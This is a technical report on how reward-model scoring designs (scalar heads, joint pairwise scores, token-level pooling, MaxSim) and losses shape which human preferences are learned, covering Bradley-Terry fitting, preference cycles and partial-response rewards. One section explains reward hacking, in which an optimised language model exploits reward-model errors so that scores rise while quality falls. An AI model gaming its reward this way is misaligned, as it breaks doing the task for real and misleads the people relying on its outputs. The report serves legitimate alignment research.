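# How a Reward Model's Scoring Design Affects Which Human Preferences It Learns

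## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is, and is usually built from a language model. Developers train one because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from these comparisons and can then score far more text than the people who made them could read. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preference data for a reward model, then optimise the language model to write responses that score well.

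A reward model can compute its score from one response alone, from two responses read together, from separate scores for each token, or from matches between the tokens of two texts. Each method limits what can affect the score, so the choice of method may influence which preferences the model learns from a given set of comparisons.

### Preference data

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response gives the steps, the other recommends a dry cleaner, and a human labeler marks the first as better.

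*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so many of the pairs had no answer that everyone would accept.

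A comparison also carries little information. It records which response won, but usually not by how much or why. If the winner was more accurate, more polite and longer, the label is the same whichever of those qualities led the labeler to choose it.

### From text to one number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates each token's list using information from other tokens, through an operation called attention. In most current models, attention uses only earlier tokens. A token's final list is called its hidden state. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on a four-billion-parameter model in which each hidden state has 2,560 numbers.

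A language model's last layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, a small layer that turns the hidden state into one number. They join the prompt and response into a single text, run the model over it once (a forward pass) and use the hidden state of the final token, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes. This hidden state can draw on the whole text because the final token comes last. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all the other tokens, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

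### The Bradley-Terry loss

An untrained scalar head gives arbitrary numbers. Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one human choice, and nearly everyone uses a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats the chance that a person prefers one response as the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

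Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.69 (the sigmoid of 0.8), and the loss is 0.37. If the labeler had picked the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The strength of this effect is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.31 for this pair, 0.5 for a tie, and close to 1 when the model confidently favors the rejected response.

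The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The shift can even differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as adding any constant $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. To combine several reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

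### Design, loss and use

People mix up three decisions when they discuss reward models: how the model computes its score (the scoring design), what quantity training minimises (the training loss), and what to do with the score afterwards.

In *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks*, Ai, Wang and colleagues (2018) distinguished a model's training loss from its scoring function for search engines, which face the similar problem of ranking documents by relevance. They observed that researchers had invented many losses that compare pairs or whole lists of documents, but that nearly all of the resulting models still scored each document in isolation. The comparisons affect these models' weights during training, but a trained model gives a document the same score even if every other document in the list is replaced.

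The standard reward model learns from pairs of responses but scores each response separately, which is why "pairwise" and "pointwise" each have two meanings. "Pairwise" may describe a loss that compares two scores or an input that contains two responses. "Pointwise" may describe labels that rate each example separately or scoring in which the model receives one response at a time. A scalar-head model with a Bradley-Terry loss is pairwise in its loss and pointwise in its scoring. In this report, both words refer to scoring. Pointwise scoring means that the model scores each response without seeing any other, even if it learned from pairs, and pairwise scoring means that it receives two responses together in one input.

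A reward model's scoring design and its training loss can vary separately. Yang and colleagues score several responses jointly and train with a loss that, for two responses, is the Bradley-Terry loss. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) also scores two responses jointly, but its loss treats each score as a separate yes-or-no classification. If an experiment changes both the design and the loss, we can't tell which of them produced a difference.

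*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for a reward model: selecting data for fine-tuning, supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, and choosing among responses while a user waits. The third is often done with best-of-n, where the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. These uses constrain the reward model's design, because best-of-n needs only an ordering of the responses, while reinforcement learning usually needs a number for a single response. A reward model that reads responses in pairs can produce that number only if it is given another response to compare it with.

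### Four scoring designs

The scalar head gives the simplest formula. With $h_T$ for the hidden state at the last of $T$ tokens, and $w$ and $b$ for the learned weights of the head,

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T(x,y) + b$$

Most open reward models take this form, Lambert reports, through a ready-made class in a widely used software library.

A joint pairwise score takes both responses as input:

$$s(x,y_1,y_2) = f\big([x;\,y_1;\,y_2]\big)$$

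The brackets stand for the three texts joined end to end, and a positive $s$ means that the first response is better. Jiang and colleagues argue for this design by saying that good language models produce responses that differ only slightly, and that even people find quality hard to judge without a direct comparison. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that $s(x,y_1,y_2)$ equals $-s(x,y_2,y_1)$, so the verdict can change with the order of the responses. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the order during training to reduce this problem, and at test time they run every pair in both orders.

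Yang and colleagues extend the idea to more than two responses by putting all the candidates into one long input and reading a score from the last token of each. Tokens in their model can attend only to earlier tokens, so a response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it. The first response therefore gets an effectively pointwise score, and only the last gets a score that depends on all the others. They also shuffle the order in training.

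Token-level scoring gives every token a score of its own and then combines them:

$$r(x,y) = \operatorname{pool}_{t=1,\dots,T}\big(w^\top h_t(x,y) + b\big)$$

The pooling operation may be a sum, a mean, a maximum or a minimum. If it picks only the last token's score, the formula is the same as the scalar head. Models that check reasoning often score individual tokens or steps. Lambert describes an outcome reward model as predicting at each token whether the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model as scoring each step of the reasoning. Token scores can also be learned from ordinary comparisons. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) does this with a sum, an average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum, and warns that a sum of positive token scores favours longer responses.

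MaxSim comes from search. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, encode a query and a document separately, keep a vector for every token, and compare the vectors only at the end, an arrangement called late interaction. For texts with token vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and $b_1,\dots,b_k$,

$$\operatorname{MaxSim}(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j=1,\dots,k} a_i^\top b_j$$

Each product $a_i^\top b_j$ measures how similar two tokens are, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score adds up each query token's highest similarity. Take a query of two tokens and a document of three. If the first query token has similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 to the document's tokens, and the second has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, and the other four similarities are ignored. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) points out that a document with several strong matches for a query token therefore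 gets no more credit than a document with one. Every query token also counts equally, which *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) aims to change with learned weights. A longer document gives each query token more chances of a good match, so the score can favour longer documents. In a reward model, the two texts could be the prompt and the response, or a response and a reference answer.

### What each score can depend on, and what ranking costs

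| Design | What the score can depend on | Model runs to rank n responses | Runs for n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | The prompt and the whole response, through the last hidden state | n | 8 |
| Joint pairwise | The prompt, both responses and their order | n(n−1)/2 with one order per pair, n(n−1) with both | 28 or 56 |
| Joint over all n | The prompt, the response and the responses placed before it | 1 long run | 1 |
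| Pooled token scores | The prompt and the response, through every token's score | n | 8 |
| MaxSim between prompt and response | The best match in the response for each prompt token | n + 1 shorter runs, then the token comparisons | 9 |

A joint run over eight responses takes more compute than a run over one, because it has to process all eight. Compared with eight separate runs, it saves compute mainly by processing the prompt once instead of eight times. Yang and colleagues measured up to 3.9 times lower latency with four responses, but they work with images and video, where the shared context often makes up most of the input. The saving is much smaller with a short text prompt and long responses.

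A pairwise scorer can be used without comparing every pair of responses. Jiang and colleagues find a single winner among n responses with n−1 comparisons by checking the current best response against each new one in turn, although their full set of comparisons picked better responses. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks attempts by software agents, uses the Swiss system from chess tournaments to make 20 comparisons among eight attempts instead of 28. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results to give each attempt one score. Here the formula only summarises the scorer's verdicts and is not used to train the scorer. Because each attempt gets a single score, the summary also loses any cycle in the verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

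Much of MaxSim's speed in search comes from encoding documents once, before anyone types a query. Khattab and Zaharia report re-ranking more than 170 times faster than with a model that reads the query and document together. A reward model mostly scores text that a language model has just written, so it loses most of the benefit of encoding in advance.

### Which texts interact

In search engineering, a cross-encoder is a model that reads the query and document together instead of encoding them separately. The usual reward model is a cross-encoder for the prompt and response, since the response's tokens can draw on the prompt at every layer. But it encodes the two competing responses in separate runs, and the loss compares only their final scores.

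Among the alternatives to a scalar head, joint scoring adds interaction between responses, while MaxSim replaces the standard model's interaction between prompt and response with a fixed matching rule. Evidence from search that late interaction beats comparing one vector per text therefore does not imply that it would beat a scalar head that reads prompt and response together.

Ai and colleagues describe a case from search where an item's score should plausibly depend on the items it is compared with. Someone who searches for a musician's name may want tour dates if most of the results are recent, and a biography if most are old, so the relevance of each page depends on the rest of the list. The case is weaker for a reward model. People do compare responses when they label them, but a developer usually wants a response that is good in itself, and a score that changes with the competing response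 is awkward to maximise.

### Reward models that write out a judgment

Some reward models produce text before they produce a verdict. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call these generative, as opposed to discriminative models that output only a number. A generative model may write a critique and end with a grade, or compare two responses and name the better one, so it too can score pointwise or pairwise. (A third kind, the implicit reward model, has no head at all and takes its reward from a language model's own probabilities.)

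In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a pointwise judge of this sort on pairs and compared it with a scalar-head model that had the same eight-billion-parameter base and the same data. The scalar head did better on RewardBench, a standard test of preference accuracy, with 86.3% against 84.3%. On RMBench, which varies the style of the responses, the judge scored 78.7% and the scalar head 70.3%. But the judge also had written criteria to work from, a stage of reinforcement learning and more computation per verdict, so its advantage on RMBench can't be attributed to the scoring design alone.

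### Why the design could matter when the data are the same

Many different scoring functions can fit the same finite set of comparisons. If the chosen response in every pair is both more accurate and longer, a function that scores accuracy gets every pair right, and so does a function that counts words. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) argues more generally that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. Something other than the data must therefore determine which one the model learns, and the scoring design is one candidate.

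In the formulas above, a scalar head adds the constant $b$ once to each response, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss and its gradient is zero. With summed token scores, $b$ is added once per token, and the difference between the two responses contains $b(T_c - T_r)$, where $T_c$ and $T_r$ are their lengths. Training can then produce a preference for length by adjusting $b$ alone. A scalar head can also learn to favour length, but only if the last hidden state carries information about it. Both models could fit the imaginary dataset perfectly, but the summing model can do so much more easily by learning to favour length instead of the intended preference.

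Another reason, according to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that a model that scores each response separately depends on which responses the training data included, whereas an ideal model that takes both responses as input does not. The paper grants that with finite data and imperfect models, the two-response model may depend on them too, so the size of its advantage has to be measured.

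In practice, the same comparisons can produce reward models that favor different responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using the same data and design and varying only the random seeds, five for pretraining and five for fine-tuning. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, in both summarization and dialogue.

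If a random seed can change what a reward model prefers, a different scoring rule surely can too. But two models trained with different seeds would disagree a good deal even if their designs had no effect, so a comparison of designs needs several seeds to be informative. It also needs to use the same base model throughout. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds value biases that differ by base model even when the preference data and training settings are identical.

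### Distribution shift and reward hacking

The disagreements did not show up on held-out data because that data resembled the training data. Using a reward model creates distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Best-of-n picks out extreme responses, and reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it writes text unlike anything the labelers compared. High scores then come increasingly from the reward model's mistakes. This leads to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the thing people wanted stays the same or gets worse. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, which limits the drift but does not correct the mistakes. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summarization models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries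 that were too short, and those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Combining five reward models reduced such failures but did not eliminate them, because all five sometimes made the same error. The models in each ensemble also shared a scoring design, so combining them could not be expected to remove an error that came from the design.

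## What mathematical analysis shows each scoring rule can learn

Some scoring designs cause errors because they cannot express the right answer. A reward model that gives each response a single number can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, however much data it is trained on. Mathematical analysis can prove limits like this without an experiment. It can also show that several reward functions fit the same data equally well, but it usually can't show which one training will produce.

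### A cycle that one number cannot fit

Suppose labelers prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. These preferences are intransitive. A scalar score gives each response a single number, so the gaps $r_A - r_B$, $r_B - r_C$ and $r_C - r_A$ always add up to zero. To predict 0.7 for each comparison, every gap would have to be $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, which adds up to 2.54 rather than zero.

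The best compromise follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. For a comparison with gap $d$ that the first response wins 70% of the time, the expected loss is

$$\ell(d) = -0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log\sigma(-d) = \log(1+e^{-d}) + 0.3\,d$$

Over the whole cycle the $0.3\,d$ terms cancel, because the gaps add up to zero. The remaining term is convex, so its average is lowest when all three gaps are equal, and therefore zero. The best scalar fit thus gives A, B and C the same score, predicts 0.5 for every comparison and has a loss of 0.693. A model that predicted 0.7 each time would have a loss of 0.611. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 predict the preferred response correctly in two of the three comparisons, but the error on the third is large enough to raise the average loss to 0.918.

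A scalar head, pooled token scores and MaxSim between prompt and response each give a response one number that doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so none of these scoring rules can also represent a preference for C over A, whichever loss is used in training.

A model that reads each response separately can still represent a cycle if it outputs more than a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that reads one response at a time and outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. Suppose A has ratings 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7. A beats B in five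 of the nine possible draws, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, so the distributions contain a cycle. The paper's final score is the average rating, which is 5 for all three responses, so reducing each distribution to a single number removes the cycle.

### Joint scores and the order of the responses

A joint pairwise score can fit the original cycle simply by outputting 0.847 for the inputs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). However, its output can be inconsistent when the order of the responses changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, attribute this inconsistency to how language models encode position and to their one-directional attention, and say the output stays highly asymmetric even after training on shuffled pairs.

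A simple formula enforces consistency:

$$\tilde{s}(x,y_1,y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(x,y_1,y_2) - s(x,y_2,y_1)\big]$$

If the raw score is 1.2 when A comes first and −0.4 when B comes first, both orders favor A, with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.60. The corrected score is 0.8 for A over B and −0.8 for B over A, which gives A a probability of 0.69 in either order. The correction does not reduce the model's expressive power, because a score that was already consistent stays the same, but it doubles the number of model runs.

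### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues wanted the expressive power of a joint score at the price of a scalar head. Their General Preference Model runs once per response, as a scalar-head model does, but turns the last hidden state into a vector (an embedding) instead of a number. A fixed rule then compares two vectors. In two dimensions the rule is

$$s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = v_i^\top R\, v_j, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

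and the sigmoid of $s$ is the probability that $y_i$ wins. With $v_i = (a_i, b_i)$, the product works out as $b_i a_j - a_i b_j$. Swapping the responses flips its sign, so the order problem can't arise, and a response compared with itself scores zero. Mathematicians call a matrix with this property skew-symmetric. For longer vectors, $R$ repeats the same two-by-two block along its diagonal, and the model gives each block a weight $\lambda$ that depends on the prompt.

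The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each response $i$ has the vector $(1, r_i)$, so the product is $r_i - r_j$, the difference between the two responses' scores.

In practice Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length one. In two dimensions each response is then a point on a circle at some angle $\theta$, and the product becomes $\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. If all the angles lie within half a circle, the response with the larger angle always wins and the model behaves like a ranking. If they go all the way round, it can hold a cycle. Put C at 0°, B at 120° and A at 240°, so that the vectors are

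$$v_C = (1,\,0), \qquad v_B = (-0.5,\,0.866), \qquad v_A = (-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

Each response is now 120° ahead of the one it should beat. The scores for A over B, B over C and C over A are all $\sin 120° = 0.866$, which gives each preference a probability of 0.704. A weight of $\lambda = 0.978$ brings each probability to exactly 0.7 and the loss to 0.611.

The expressiveness theorem extends this to any pattern of preferences. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length $2k$ can exactly reproduce any table $P$ of scores between $k$ responses, provided that $P_{ij} = -P_{ji}$. In their proof, the first half of response $i$'s vector has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the second half is row $i$ of the table divided by two. Up to the order of the coordinates, the product of two such vectors is $\tfrac{1}{2}P_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}P_{ji}$, which equals $P_{ij}$.

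The recipe needs vectors with twice as many dimensions as there are responses, and a language model can write an unlimited number of responses. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained used between 2 and 8 dimensions. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model with a fixed number of dimensions can represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it, such as three answers with different flaws and one good answer. A two-dimensional model can't, because a vector beats only those in the half circle to one side of it, and vectors confined to half a circle can't form a cycle. Four dimensions are enough for some cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle to which no response that beats all its members can be added.

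Their remedy is to add the two kinds of score:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \big(r_i - r_j\big) + v_i^\top W v_j$$

where $W$ is again skew-symmetric. The idea rests on a theorem from game theory that splits any consistent pairwise score into a ranking and a purely cyclic remainder. For a finite set of responses, the ranking part of a response is its average score against all of them. In the 0.7 cycle each response wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so all the averages are zero. That is why the best scalar fit was flat: the example contains no ranking at all. If a fourth response D has a scalar of 3 and the others have 0, D beats each of them by at least 2 whatever its vector is, and the cycle among A, B and C survives. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference accuracy, Huang and colleagues report a gain of 1.23% with a two-billion-parameter base model.

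### Do people's preferences form cycles?

Whether this matters for reward models depends on how often cycles occur in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on four small datasets of cycles. The Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the comparisons correctly, and the General Preference Model predicted 100%. A scalar score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so these results agree with the algebra. But the researchers built these cycles themselves from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They changed the criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness.

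A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that if three or more labelers draw their rankings at random, even with some rankings more likely than others, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

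This result is weaker than it appears because it requires only one cycle among hundreds of responses, and a reward model might still get nearly every comparison right. With few responses, a cycle is unlikely. If three labelers each pick one of the six rankings of three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Labelers who partly agree should produce fewer cycles.

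The available measurements of human choices cover things other than language-model responses. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) counted three-way cycles in data on sushi, jokes, films and an election, and tested whether models that can represent cycles predict choices better. The third column below gives each dataset's number of comparisons divided by its number of possible pairs.

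| Data | Items | Comparisons per pair | Three-way loops that are cycles | Accuracy of Bradley-Terry | Best accuracy of a model that can fit cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, short list | 10 | 2,222 | 0% | 65.49% | 65.51% |
| Election | 16 | 369 | 0.44% | 65.31% | 65.35% |
| Jokes | 100 | 180 | 1.77% | 62.36% | 62.43% |
| Sushi, long list | 100 | 5 | 26.87% | 65.82% | 65.93% |

Duan and colleagues read these figures as evidence that intransitivity is widespread. Yet the share of cycles falls steadily as the number of comparisons per pair rises, as it would if sampling noise produced them. If a coin toss decided every pair, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, and with only five comparisons per pair, many close pairs on the long sushi list are nearly coin tosses. (The share was 0.19% in the film data, but most pairs of films were never compared.) The models that can represent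 cycles gained between 0.02 and 0.11 percentage points of accuracy, less than the reported margins of error. Duan and colleagues reply that average accuracy hides how much it matters to miss a cycle. In their toy example, a ranking gets two of eight relationships wrong but loses only 2.1 points of accuracy, because those two pairs are close and have few comparisons.

Cycles are more common when language models are the judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of cases for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that compared responses from two preference datasets. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that apparent cycles in such models' own preferences may arise because a model holds several orderings, each free of cycles, and follows different ones on different occasions. The cycles would then appear only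 when its choices are pooled. The paper draws an analogy with pooled human data. If the analogy holds, a reward model that fits the pooled cycle perfectly has learned a pattern that no person held in any single mood, and it might do better to represent the separate orderings.

None of these works measured cycles in repeated human comparisons of language-model responses. The sushi and election data suggest that using a single score for each response would reduce average accuracy only slightly, and that cycles are more likely to come from disagreement between people than from one person's confusion.

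### One scoring function, two losses

If a single score is adequate, the next problem is whether training recovers the right one, and here the loss can matter as much as the scoring design. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study data in which each response has a numerical rating, so that a developer can choose between two losses. Value regression fits the ratings themselves. Value-difference regression fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt:

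$$\big(f(x,y) - \rho\big)^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Big(\big[f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big] - \big[\rho - \rho'\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the ratings of $y$ and $y'$. Despite the paper's title, both losses train the same scoring function $f$, which scores each response alone. The comparison says nothing about joint scoring.

The analysis assumes that the true reward has two parts:

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x)$$

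The model can learn the first part. The second depends only on the prompt and can be anything, including something the model cannot represent. For example, raters may give higher marks to all answers on easy questions. The prompt-only part does not affect which response to a prompt is best, and it cancels when one rating is subtracted from another, as in the Bradley-Terry loss.

The two losses can produce opposite preferences from the same data and scoring function. Suppose an easy question has responses of 100 and 200 words, rated 8 and 9, and a hard question has responses of 500 and 600 words, rated 3 and 4. For both questions, the longer response is better by one point. Suppose also that the model's score is a linear function of response length. Value regression fits all four ratings together. Because the hard question has longer responses and lower ratings, the fitted line slopes down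 by 1.1 points per hundred words, so the model scores shorter responses higher and picks the worse response both times. Value-difference regression compares responses only within each question, so its slope is +1 point per hundred words and the model picks the better response both times.

Lee and colleagues bound the error of each method, measured as the mean squared error in the score after subtracting each prompt's average. Let there be $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ rated responses each, $N = N_x N_a$ ratings in total, rating noise with variance $\sigma^2$, ratings no larger than $R$ and model scores no larger than $F$. For a model that chooses from a finite list of functions, the bounds are, leaving out most constants,

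$$\text{value regression:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \Big(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big)L$$

$$\text{value-difference regression:}\quad \Big(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{FR + \sigma^2}{N}\Big)L$$

$L$ grows with the logarithm of the number of functions on the list. $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared gap between the true reward and the closest function the model can represent. More data doesn't shrink it, and value-difference regression doesn't have it. $FR$ is also divided by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and eight responses each, this makes the $FR$ term eight times smaller, which matters when the prompt-only part makes ratings much larger than the differences between responses.

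So for finite lists the bound favors differences. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression still picks worse responses when it has plenty of data, while the regret of value-difference regression is zero with a probability that quickly approaches 1. (Regret is the reward lost by taking the model's favorite response instead of the truly best one.)

Linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of $d$ known features, are less one-sided. Value regression again has error terms from the prompt-only part, and value-difference regression again has none. If there is no prompt-only part to worry about, two terms remain for each method:

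$$\text{value regression:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2\, d}{N^2} \qquad\qquad \text{value-difference regression:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2\, d_C}{N^2}$$

Here $d_C$ is the number of feature directions that vary between responses to the same prompt, so it is never larger than $d$. The quantities $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_C$ measure how far the most extreme example stands out from a typical one, using the raw features for $\alpha_0$ and the differences between features for $\alpha_C$. Either can be larger.

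Suppose one feature equals 1 for 99% of the responses to a single prompt and 2 for the rest. Nearly every pair then has the same feature value for both responses, so the difference between their ratings is only noise. Value regression can still learn the feature's weight from the common responses, because their ratings also depend on it. Here $\alpha_0^2$ is about 4 and $\alpha_C^2$ is about 50. The order reverses in a second example with two features, one that marks a rare type of prompt and one that is +1 or −1 at random for each response. Value regression has to estimate the rare feature's weight from few examples, which makes $\alpha_0^2$ about 50 if the type occurs in 1% of prompts. The rare feature cancels out in the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and $\alpha_C^2$ is 2.

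Either upper bound may be loose, so comparing them doesn't prove that one method does better. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted both methods to 200 simulated prompts with eight responses each. Without a prompt-only part, value regression had lower regret in all eight repetitions at every positive rate of informative pairs they tried. When they kept informative pairs rare and made the prompt-only part larger, value-difference regression did better.

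Their language-model experiment used 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the language model frozen, represented each response by the average of its final hidden states and trained only a linear scorer. The ratings came from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, value-difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three. With 512 responses per prompt, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

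These results concern numerical ratings and squared losses. A developer who has only comparisons can't use value regression, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether a similar trade-off holds for the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model. Still, the four-response example shows that changing the loss alone can reverse a learned preference, so a fair test of scoring designs has to keep the loss fixed.

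### Token rewards that full responses leave undetermined

Token-level scoring has the opposite problem to the cycle. There, no scalar function fits the preferences. Here, far too many functions do.

Return to the wine stain, and let the chosen response be "Rinse in cold water", with one token per word. Two sets of token rewards give it the same total:

| | Rinse | in | cold | water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
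| Even rewards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the rejected response has a total reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 in both cases, so the two cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons between full responses. After three tokens, however, the first has given a reward of 1.5 and the second has given none.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign any values to partial ones. If each token's reward is the change in value from the text before it to the text that includes it, the rewards add up to the value of the full response whatever the partial values are, so the loss is unaffected.

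None of this harms best-of-n, which uses only the total rewards, but it matters when a system uses the reward before the response is complete. ARGS does this to steer a language model without retraining it. At each step, it takes the likely next tokens, scores the text so far with each token added, and combines that score with the language model's own probability for the token. If the reward model assigns all its reward to the last token, the guidance has no effect until the response is almost complete.

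As a repair, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on partial responses too. They cut the chosen and rejected responses at the same length, let the cut versions inherit the labels of the full ones, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each length. People didn't label these fragments, and would find them hard to judge. The inherited labels nevertheless give the scores a definite meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the sigmoid of the difference between two partial scores is the probability that the first text grows into a response that beats what the second grows into:

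$$\sigma\big(r(y_1^{1:i}) - r(y_2^{1:j})\big) = P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid y_1^{1:i},\, y_2^{1:j}\big)$$

This probability depends on how the responses in the dataset continue. A promising opening gets a low score if the dataset's writers usually continued it badly, even if the language model being steered would continue it well.

The repair has another side effect, which Rashid and colleagues prove themselves. In an ordinary language model, the probability of the next token is the probability of the longer text divided by that of the shorter text, both under one distribution. With the repaired reward model, steering gives

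$$\pi(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_i(y^{1:i} \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the language model that RLHF would produce for texts of length $i$, and $\pi_{i-1}$ the one it would produce for texts one token shorter. These are two different models, so the steered output matches no single model that RLHF could have trained. An exact match would require a sum over every possible continuation at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ of them.

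Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch to get a usable method, and their summarization results support that choice. Summaries scored by a separate reward model averaged 1.57 with ARGS and 2.06 with the repaired model when both picked the best-scoring token at each step. Sampling tokens instead raised the repaired model's average to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model trained with reinforcement learning. On dialogue, the gain over ARGS was within the margin of error.

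### Which of the fitting functions training finds

In the same summarization test, the language model scored −0.11 without guidance and 1.57 with ARGS, which used a reward model trained only on full responses. The theorem shows that such a model can achieve a perfect fit even if its scores for partial responses are useless, but this model's partial scores were evidently useful.

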